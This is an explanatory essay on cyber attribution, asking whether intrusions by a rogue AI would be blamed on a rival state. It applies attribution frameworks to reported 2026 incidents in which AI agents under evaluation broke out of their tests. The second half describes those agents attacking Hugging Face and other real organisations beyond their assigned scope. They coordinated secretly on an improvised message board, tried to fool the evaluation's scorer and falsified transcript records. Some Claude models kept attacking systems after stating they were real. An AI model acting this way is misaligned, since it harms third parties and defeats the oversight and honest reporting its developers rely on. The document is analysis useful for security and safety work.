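# Whether a rogue AI's intrusions would be mistaken for a rival state's

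## How investigators decide who is behind an intrusion

When a government finds an intruder in its computer networks, its investigators try to establish who is responsible, a judgement security specialists call attribution. It can stop at a list of machines or go as far as identifying a foreign government. Rupp and Paulus (2023) point out in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* that a state's choice of political response depends primarily on whether it knows who was behind the operation.

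Suppose an AI system, acting without instructions from anyone, breaks into a defence ministry's computers during a crisis with a rival state. It copies files and asks for nothing, and the rival employs hackers who do the same sort of thing. When the ministry discovers the intrusion, its investigators don't know that an AI acted alone, and they have only the traces it left. They may conclude that an AI with no government behind it was responsible, or that the rival has a new capability.

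### Two kinds of rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes actions, here intrusions, that no person, company or government directed it to take. If an intelligence service directs an agent (an AI model set up to act through software tools over many steps) to break into a foreign ministry and then leaves it alone for a month, the agent is still the state's tool, even though no one supervised it. But if a company asks an agent to finish a programming job, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to get something it needs, the agent is rogue, even though a person started it. A rogue AI intrusion occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

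The evidence available to investigators depends on whether the AI agent is still running under its developer's control. A *stray agent* exceeds its instructions while its developer still runs it. The developer's computers hold a log of what the model received, what it wrote and which commands it ran, and somebody can switch it off. Proving what a stray agent did therefore depends mainly on whether the developer checks the log and tells the victim. An *escaped agent* has copied itself to machines outside its developer's control and keeps itself running there on computing power that it rents or steals. There may be no such log of what it did after it escaped.

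### From machine to sponsor

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three answers to the question of who is responsible for an intrusion: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. The person at the keys is the operator, who carries out the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible is the sponsor, who orders it or benefits from it.

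Lin's example shows how far removed the computer used in an intrusion can be from the person operating it and from whoever is ultimately responsible. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. He does so through a computer he has compromised in Arkansas, which belongs to an 84-year-old named Karen. The head of George's group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Over dinner two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey that he was having problems with some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco, but neither man mentioned hacking.

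Investigators would begin with the network address of Karen's computer, subpoena her internet provider for her name, and search the machine. They might find malware on it that periodically contacts an address in Greece. They could run out of evidence at any of these steps. Even if they traced the intrusion to George's computer, that would not prove George was typing, and they could not tell from the computer whether a complaint over dinner amounted to an order.

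If the intruder is an agent instead of George, the bottom of the ladder looks the same, since an agent needs machines and network addresses like any other intruder. The operator is a piece of software, and the top rung is empty. Lin's wording for the operator rung also covers a person who otherwise set the intrusion in motion, which for a stray agent could lead investigators to an engineer who started a job and never asked for an intrusion.

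It is hard to tell when an intrusion has no sponsor, because the trail looks much the same whether the sponsor is hiding or does not exist. Some states deliberately hide their involvement. In the assessment it published alongside *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, described Russian influence campaigns as designed to be deniable, with front organisations and intermediaries. Investigators who have seen this practice before will be slow to conclude that no sponsor exists just because they cannot find one.

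Official descriptions of attribution allow investigators to conclude, correctly in the case of a rogue AI, that no government had a role in an intrusion. *Cyber Threats to Elections*, an ODNI glossary, defines attribution as determining the "perpetrators and/or sponsors" of an operation. The 2017 background paper divides the judgement into four parts: whether the incident was isolated, who the likely perpetrator was, what the motives may have been, and whether a foreign government had a role in ordering or leading it.

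Lin notes that investigators usually turn to attribution only after deciding that a computer's odd behaviour comes from foul play rather than an accident or a flaw in a program, and that they often presume malice because such behaviour so rarely has an innocent cause. The developer of a stray AI agent would call its intrusion a malfunction, but the victim would find log entries of somebody scanning a network, taking a password and copying files. So the investigators decide that the intrusion was intentional before they have a suspect, and then look for someone who could have intended it.

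Lin writes that naming the party ultimately responsible for an intrusion is largely a legal and political matter, and that states usually answer for what emanates from within their borders, with important and controversial exceptions. A government could therefore know that a foreign company's AI agent had strayed and still hold the company's home state responsible. Any dispute would then be over responsibility, since the government would not have mistaken the agent for the state's own hackers.

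### Attribution as a process

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as work on three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts ask how the intrusion happened. Operational analysts combine the technical findings with other information, including the political context, and build competing hypotheses about what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker ran it. At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts ask who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic level. Investigators can use log files to show how an intruder got in, but they can only hypothesize about the motive.

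Rid and Buchanan observe that geopolitical context, or even intuition, sometimes raises a suspicion before any technical indicator does, and that the suspicion then informs the technical analysis. How thoroughly anyone investigates depends on the damage. A company or agency may ignore an intrusion that causes no obvious harm, or investigate it only partly. Rid and Buchanan therefore argue that attribution is "what states make of it", meaning that its quality depends on the time, skill and political capital that a government puts in.

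If a rogue AI gets into a minor server and breaks nothing, investigators may do no more than fix the vulnerability it used. An intrusion into a defence ministry during a crisis will prompt a large investigation, and investigators may well suspect the rival state from the start.

### How analysts record and group intrusions

Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, gave analysts a standard way to write an intrusion down. The unit is the event, a single step by the intruder, and every event has four corners: an *adversary* uses a *capability* (tools and techniques) over some *infrastructure* (addresses, servers, accounts) against a *victim*. Formally, an event is a list in which each entry carries its own confidence value *c*:

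E = ⟨⟨adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨capability, c₂⟩, ⟨infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨victim, c₄⟩, …⟩

Analysts also record the time, the phase of the operation, the result and other details. They start from the corners they can see and follow the links to the others. For example, malware on a victim's machine might contact a server, and traffic to that server might reveal other victims. The adversary corner is likely to be empty when the intrusion is discovered. Caltagirone and colleagues divide that corner into the operator and the "customer", or sponsor, who stands to gain.

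A rogue AI fits three of the model's corners easily but fits the adversary corner poorly. One of the model's axioms is that adversaries (individuals, groups and organisations, inside or outside the victim's organisation) act to satisfy needs. Another is that the adversary and victim always have a relationship, however distant or indirect. Caltagirone and colleagues describe the needs behind that relationship as social and political: money, standing among hackers, national power. An agent that took a password to finish a programming job had no such need. An analyst who follows the axiom will keep looking for one, and can easily think of a plausible one when the victim is a defence ministry.

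For the capability corner of the Diamond Model, analysts commonly take their vocabulary from ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The catalogue describes what intruders do as tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. A tactic is the aim of a step, such as getting in. A technique is a general way of achieving that aim, such as a deceptive email. A procedure is the exact way the technique is carried out. In a breach of the security firm RSA that Rid and Buchanan recount, the procedure was an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan", sent to small groups of junior employees, with an Excel file that exploited a flaw in their software. Many intruders share that tactic and technique, but far fewer would share the procedure, so procedures are better for telling groups apart. ATT&CK also lists known groups with the techniques each has used, which makes comparison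 quick but also makes partial matches easy to find.

Analysts do not normally go straight from an intrusion to a name. They cluster first. In the procedure that Caltagirone and colleagues lay out, an analyst fixes the question (which of these events are the work of one adversary?), then chooses the features to compare and gives each a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

FV = ⟨⟨f₁, w₁⟩, ⟨f₂, w₂⟩, …, ⟨fₙ, wₙ⟩⟩

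In one worked example, an analyst starts with 17 events and chains of events and groups those that share a network address, a piece of malware and a particular sequence of three steps. This produces three groups and leaves three items ungrouped. The analyst then compares each new event with the existing groups and adds it to the most similar one, or leaves it out if the match is too weak.

Investigators give a group a lasting name only at the end of their analysis. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, a security company's account of its own method, moves from a cluster to a temporary name to a named intrusion set. ODNI's glossary defines an intrusion set as a group of incidents with similar actors, methods or signatures. The press more often uses the term APT ("advanced persistent threat") group, which means a capable hacking group that analysts track over years, usually with ties to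 a state. ODNI advises its own analysts against using "APT" because it is too unspecific. Analysts construct these groups, and Rid and Buchanan report that one company or agency may draw the boundary of a campaign more widely than another does from the same kind of material.

When investigators cluster intrusions, they can wrongly group two unrelated activities because both used a public tool or the same shared hosting. The misplaced activity then becomes part of the group's definition, so further unrelated events match it. Caltagirone and colleagues call this error overfitting. A rogue AI that used free tools and rented servers could be attributed to a state group in this way, even if nobody had planted clues to frame that state (a false flag).

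### What evidence counts

*Technical evidence* is what the intruder leaves on machines: malware, addresses, fragments of code. The rarer it is, the more it helps identify the intruder. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared key modules with a later spying tool, Duqu. The code was not in wide circulation, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both, according to Rid and Buchanan. Stuxnet also used four or five previously unknown software flaws, and testing it would have required centrifuges of the Iranian type, which put it beyond any non-state group and most governments. Inferring from an intrusion's difficulty that a state was behind it works only while difficult intrusions require a state's resources. A capable AI might find software flaws without those resources, but it would still need them to obtain centrifuges.

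*Behavioural evidence* comes from an intruder's habits, such as working hours, slang in file names and the care taken to cover tracks. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, they showed that the hackers' command-and-control machines, which passed instructions to compromised computers, were active during Shanghai office hours and went quiet at lunch, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan caution that working hours and language are easy to fake. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that AI is now removing much of the trace of human habits from intrusions. Its argument concerns people who use AI as a tool, so an intrusion without those traces might come from a rogue AI or from a state's hackers using a good AI agent.

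*Evidence of motive* comes mostly from the choice of target. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, stolen product designs suggest economic espionage, and stolen papers on political or military strategy suggest an intelligence service. When malware called Gauss turned up in Lebanese financial institutions in 2012, observers suspected that its operators were looking for evidence of money laundering by Hizballah.

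*Secret intelligence* comes from outside the intrusion, from sources such as intercepted calls, informants and satellite pictures. It proved valuable in the case of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other US bodies that came to light in 1998. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI's investigators. Defense Department analysts joined in early 1999 and added signals and human intelligence to the forensic data. They also reviewed overhead imagery of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan write that this wider material let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

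When a government blames a state for an intrusion, it relies most on secret intelligence. Malware seldom reveals who ordered an operation, but an intercepted conversation between the people who ordered it can settle the question. Technical traces alone do not settle it. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes a hypothetical operation carried out during Moscow business hours, from a Russian address, by someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. It says this evidence is clearly not enough, because it would fit any hacker in Russia or anyone posing as one.

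A link to an identifiable person also strengthens a case, although security firms disagree about how much. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher traced the online handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping, found his photo album, and matched the buildings in a folder called "office" to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. A rogue AI has no personal life that could leave such evidence. Intelligence collection is also biased toward the enemies governments expect, and they have had little reason to expect a rogue AI. The US attribution of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea reportedly drew on monitoring equipment already in place, and Lin remarks that placing such equipment requires first deciding that a particular adversary is worth watching.

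### What "high confidence" means

US intelligence agencies attach two separate measures to a judgement. One is likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that binds them, fixes the terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

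The other measure is confidence, which describes the basis for the judgement, including the number and quality of the sources and the strength of the reasoning. Agencies usually give it as low, moderate or high, and "high confidence" does not translate into a percentage. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, a security company's adaptation of an ODNI scale, ties high confidence to consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps and few assumptions. Analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

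US intelligence agencies also differ in how they assign confidence levels. The National Intelligence University examined this in a paper that used information up to April 2019 and that ODNI released in 2024. It found that most agencies used the same three levels but applied different criteria. All looked first at the quality of the sources, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The university also noted an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate". Agencies can disagree even in a joint assessment. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's government had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

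The directive requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when the uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have a high impact. A rogue AI in a ministry's network during a crisis would seem to meet both conditions. But the requirement covers only alternatives that the analysts find plausible. If none of them thinks of a rogue AI, they can still attribute the intrusion to a rival state with high confidence, because good sources and coherent reasoning about the known suspects are enough for that rating.

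### Resembling a state and being blamed on one

An intrusion can look like a state's work without anyone blaming the state. An analyst may find that the intruder used tools, servers or methods that a known group has used, and can report this without saying who was responsible. Blaming a state requires identifying it as a suspect, attributing a motive to it and deciding to accuse it.

Investigators can readily name suspects because the usual list is short. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counted more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicated foreign states in malicious cyber activity, all concerning China, Iran, Russia or North Korea. In a hypothetical scenario from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, officials cannot tell who used widely available AI tools to steal defence data. The scenario's candidates are a state-backed team, a proxy under partial direction and an independent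 criminal group, and do not include an AI acting on nobody's behalf.

A crisis gives a rival state a motive for an intrusion, and Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts at every level may lean towards the finding they expect. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators discover that the group behind the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco consisted of Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia. The investigators might be tempted to assume that Iran had tasked the group, whether or not the evidence linked it to Tehran. They would have identified the operators correctly but wrongly assumed a sponsor. Investigators who correctly worked out that an AI agent had carried out an intrusion could make the same mistake by assuming that somebody must have sent it.

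Politicians decide whether to accuse anyone publicly, and they consider more than the evidence. Edwards, Furnas, Forrest and colleagues (2017) model the decision as a game in which the victim's best move depends on how much it knows, how vulnerable the attacker is to a response, how damaging each outcome would be, and what each side believes about the other. A government may be sure who attacked it and still say nothing, or it may only hint. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Aramco attack in a speech and mentioned Iran's cyber efforts a few paragraphs later. He never connected the two, but the international press widely took the speech as an accusation. Rid and Buchanan expect that in serious cases political events may move faster than the investigation, so that leaders decide on whatever the analysts have by then.

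Companies are freer to report that an intrusion resembles earlier ones without saying who was behind it. In 2013, the security firm Kaspersky exposed the spying campaigns Miniduke and Icefog in reports that described the intruders' tools and methods in detail but did not name even a suspected country.

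## What Hugging Face could tell about its attacker in July 2026

For about a week in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated an intruder that it could describe in some detail but not identify. The intruder turned out to be several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers. OpenAI had told them to exploit software flaws only in the practice targets of a test called ExploitGym. They were stray agents, because nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face and OpenAI was still running them.

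Both companies published accounts of the intrusion, and outside researchers later read the agents' messages. These sources let us compare what Hugging Face concluded before it knew who was responsible with what actually happened.

### The activity of 9 to 13 July

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the company's technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. A count by day appears in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

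| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up command and control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's server clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source-code systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing further access, cleaning up |

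OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. On the Saturday, the agents took an action every 11 seconds on average. They worked from a code-running service that they had taken over at a third company. By the end, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained the equivalent of an administrator's control over one cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

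Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several weak signals that would have meant little separately. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says the reconnaissance had appeared only as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face then removed the intruder, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

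The timing would not have helped an investigator looking for office hours like those that exposed the Chinese officers charged in 2014. The busiest day was a Saturday, but human intruders may also prefer weekends, when fewer defenders are at work. Accounts also disagree about the pattern of activity. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on the same day as the technical timeline. As summarised in Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the post-mortem describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a fourth day of intense activity. In the daily counts, the second day is quiet and the third is the busiest.

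### What Hugging Face said on 16 July

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous agent framework that appeared to be built on a security-research harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and returns the results to the model. Security researchers use such harnesses to let a model look for flaws without a person typing each command.

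Both inferences were right, and Hugging Face made them five days before OpenAI came forward. But Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used, or even whether someone had bypassed the safeguards on a provider's hosted model or used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. It offered no motive and did not say who was running the agents. In terms of the Diamond Model, Hugging Face could describe the capability, the infrastructure and the victim, but for the adversary it could identify only the kind of software that had acted as the operator.

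Hugging Face could not tell what kind of attacker it faced from the security-research harness alone. A company might use such a harness in an internal test, but a criminal or an intelligence service could equally have adapted a researcher's tool.

Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. By 16 July it had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, explains that the company retrieved logs from the agents' external base while it was stopping the intrusion, and matched them with records from its own platform. A victim with only its own server logs would have known less. Even with this evidence, Hugging Face could not name the model or its owner.

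In the disclosure, the company also said that AI-driven analysis helped it separate real damage from "decoy activity", a term that implies the intruder meant to mislead. It did not specify which activity it meant. The agents did leave a lot of confusing material, but later accounts explain it without supposing that the agents meant to deceive the defenders.

### Traces that suggested a machine

The large number of actions pointed to automation, particularly because most of them failed. According to the *technical timeline*, the agents tried many paths that led nowhere, switched channels when something blocked them, and kept returning to earlier leads. The timeline adds that a capable human could have found and exploited the same flaws. Investigators of Stuxnet could rule out most suspects because the attack was so difficult, but difficulty was of little use here. Nor did the number of actions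 indicate whether a state, a criminal or no one controlled the automated system.

A more peculiar clue was that the agents often repeated steps that had already succeeded. A human team has little reason to break in again by the same route once it has what it came for. The Cloud Security Alliance attributed the repetition to parallel workers failing to coordinate or losing track of earlier work. OpenAI found in its records that agents in separate test runs had reproduced a technique another agent had already used on Hugging Face, which supports the first explanation.

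The agents also mixed skill with incompetence in a way that people seldom do. Drawing on the post-mortem, iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that advanced moves gave way to malformed or pointless commands. The agents tried to solve their test using Hugging Face's own infrastructure as part of their command and control, which the post-mortem's contributors thought was too clumsy a route for any human to have taken.

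The best evidence that a language model took part was the thousands of lines of incoherent writing Hugging Face found in its activity logs. SANS describes the record as polluted with agents' monologues. This almost proves a language model was involved, because neither people nor ordinary malware write out their reasoning in a victim's log files. But the text was an accident of how somebody set up these agents. The Cloud Security Alliance thought it came from a leaking harness or a failure in running the model, and warned that its observations might not hold for later attacks, as models improve or experienced people direct them.

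Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, adds that an attacker of this kind does not pause between phases or tire of failure. The claim about pauses is hard to reconcile with the quiet day the post-mortem records.

Most of these indicators became public on 27 July, after the developer had admitted the agent was its own, which made the agent's habits easier to recognise. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July is better evidence that investigators can identify an agent unaided. But these traces don't show whether anyone had sent the agent, because one working for a military intelligence service could also repeat itself, issue broken commands and write monologues.

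### Traces that would also fit a state or a criminal

The agents ran in many short-lived sandboxes, which are disposable computing environments. Each sandbox started from scratch, so the agents rebuilt their tools and recovered their channels each time. To an investigator, an intruder that keeps discarding its machines looks like a state group or practised criminal trying to avoid being traced, but the agents changed machines only because their sandboxes were short-lived.

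Their command and control could also be read two ways. They passed instructions and stolen material through ordinary public websites, including code-sharing and screenshot services, and moved when they had to. Human hackers also use public services because the traffic looks innocent. The security firm HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agents used as dead drops, places where one party leaves material for another to collect. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that the firm catalogued 547 objects there and retrieved 510 of them. The objects included dozens of separately named families of tools and four different command-and-control systems. A spy agency might keep several systems as spares, but many agents might also have each built what they needed without checking what the others had built. The second explanation is more likely because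 the agents also repeated work elsewhere in the intrusion.

The agents encrypted most of what they sent, in pieces, as a careful professional would. But they left many of the keys behind, and Hugging Face used an AI model to decipher most of the material. A state group can make that mistake, but analysts who expect discipline from a state would probably have treated it as evidence against state involvement.

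The agents caused more serious confusion by scattering pieces of code from their test exercises around Hugging Face's network. The code was harmless, but it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's continuing control of a computer, and responders often could not tell the two apart. When in doubt they rebuilt the system from clean copies, which they eventually did for about a third of the company's infrastructure. If investigators had taken the code for real rootkits, they would have seen an intruder planting hidden access across a company that supplies AI models and software to developers around the world. That would look like an attempt to keep access for a long time, which is more typical of an intelligence service than of a thief.

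Some of the agents' genuine actions also looked like the start of an intelligence service's attempt to reach Hugging Face's users through its software. The agents harvested cloud credentials, entered the source-code systems and downloaded private repositories. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found them clean, but it may have caught the intruder before any tampering.

Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had also made every destructive call to the company's cloud services as a dry run, a setting that simulates a command without carrying it out. Carreira took this to mean that the agents were mapping what they could do and were not trying to break things. The dry runs count against sabotage and, more weakly, against extortion, since a ransomware gang might also rehearse before locking any files. They don't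 rule out espionage, because a spy who wants to stay unnoticed would have good reason not to delete a victim's servers. Of all the traces in the case, the dry runs therefore most strongly suggested a state, although no state was involved.

### Suspects between 16 and 21 July

Nobody is known to have publicly named a state or criminal group as a suspect in the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. The trade press assumed that people were responsible but did not say who. Underhill's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (2026) described "attackers" who had used an AI agent to breach the company.

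Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made the same assumption. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported the company's view that no human seemed to have started or directed the agent's attack. Yet in the same article Delangue said the company believed it had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". Staff at OpenAI had started the tests, but Delangue meant people who would have stepped in to make use of the break-in, and there were none.

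Hugging Face had correctly identified the operator as an AI agent, but its chief executive still supposed that somebody was behind it. This is a mild form of the error in Rid and Buchanan's Aramco example.

There were plausible suspects. Forlini mentions that the security firm Sysdig had reported a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier in July, by an agent it called Jadepuffer, and had just found a version that targeted companies' trained AI models. A firm that stores AI models would be an obvious next victim. Rivalry with China was also in the news, and the intrusion became part of that debate because of how Hugging Face analyzed it. The American models it tried first refused to process attack code, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Commentators drew lessons about American safeguards and Chinese competition, but nobody is known to have suggested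 that China carried out the intrusion.

This restraint is only weak evidence about how a government would behave. Hugging Face is a private company with no duty to name a culprit, it was not in a crisis with anyone, and five days is a short time to accuse a state. A government's investigators would also discuss any suspicions in private, as Hugging Face and the FBI may have done.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

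OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised letting it continue. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, added restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began on 8 July.

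When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI asked the company whether OpenAI had been affected too. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports this, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had developed the agents, but it approached Hugging Face as another possible victim.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had been using, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because the intruder had used them in the attack. OpenAI concluded only after this reply that it was probably looking at the other end of the same intrusion.

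Paganini (2026) gave a somewhat different account in *Reuters*, based on unnamed sources. OpenAI staff reportedly found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after reading Hugging Face's post, and the two companies did not discuss the matter until about 20 July. That is hard to reconcile with a query on 16 July, unless the query went unanswered or reached people who weren't handling the incident. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. In every account, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI knew about it before OpenAI understood its own role.

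On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had run on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, it had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI had now identified the models and the company running them and given a reason for the attack, all of which Hugging Face had lacked five days earlier.

Lucie Cardiet, a threat researcher at the security firm Vectra AI, thought the case would have stayed open without OpenAI's admission. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (Cardiet, 2026) points out that there was little of what usually identifies a group, with no persona, no set of operators reusing their habits, and no fixed infrastructure. But Hugging Face held logs that included the agents' submissions to their test, and with more time it might have worked out that somebody was running ExploitGym and asked the few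 companies likely to be doing so. Its technical timeline does infer the agents' purpose from such material, but the company published it six days after OpenAI's admission, so it can't show what Hugging Face would have concluded alone. In the end, OpenAI was identified through a search of its own records and a request about some credentials.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, predicted on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the agents had run on a Chinese company's model. In his scenario, everyone knows whose model it was, so the dispute would be over China's responsibility. Investigators would have a harder time if the company stayed silent, because they would have an agent and a trail leading towards China but no admission that the intrusion was an accident.

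### What the agents were looking for

Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI gave a strange motive for it. OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. In its timeline, Hugging Face also described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

The evidence on Hugging Face's servers fits this only loosely. The intruder opened customer content in only five datasets. One quoted version of the timeline says they held solutions to ExploitGym and to CyberGym, another hacking test. The version Schneier quotes says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the two tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the agents obtained partial CyberGym solutions but never got the ExploitGym answers.

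METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different explanation on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They obtained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

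They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments, and some of those agents delegated parts of their work. The agents developed conventions for claiming a task, vetoing an action or calling a halt. They went ahead with the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

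Hugging Face could see little of this organisation. Its timeline describes a single autonomous agent, and the post-mortem includes a guess that parallel workers had lost track of one another. An investigator who had the messages, but not the facts about the test, would have found an organisation of several hundred members with a division of labour and a chain of delegated orders, and could naturally have taken it for a government's hacking unit.

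METR traces the motive to a defect in the test. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw an agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed the answers. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts too and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

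METR had much better evidence about the agents' reasons than Hugging Face did, and its explanation is supported by the agents' existing ability to produce the flags. Both accounts may still be true of different agents, since OpenAI also found that agents in several test runs had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. METR's researchers relied for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data did not include all of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also falsified a small part of the record by making it appear that they had run a different command. They did this to deceive the scorer, not to throw suspicion on anyone else.

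As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never turned on the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

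## Agent intrusions that went unnoticed or were taken for something else

Hugging Face caught its intruder within days and tried to work out who was behind it. Most of the other organisations that AI agents targeted in 2026 did neither, and learned about the activity weeks or months later from a developer or a researcher. The facts relevant to attribution in each case are what the agent did, whether the victim noticed, what the victim thought the activity was, and who explained its real cause.

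### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's admission of 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

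The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack shared its name with a real company's web address. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It carried on even after stating in its written reasoning that the system was real.

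In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a malware scanner at a security company. The model stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

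Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic says without qualification that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, although it was still trying to contact the third. It does not say whether the security company was one of the two it reached.

PyPI's security systems did remove the package automatically, without needing to establish who had uploaded it. Malicious packages are common. In August, Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* mentioned one attacker who had uploaded almost 850 of them to npm, another software registry. If the security company had discovered the theft on its own, it would probably have suspected a criminal, because credential thieves plant packages, collect passwords and log in with them.

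Meta had a similar incident at the same contractor. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an unnamed organisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had reported, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the victim had noticed the intrusion.

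### The agent that a student took for a human hacker

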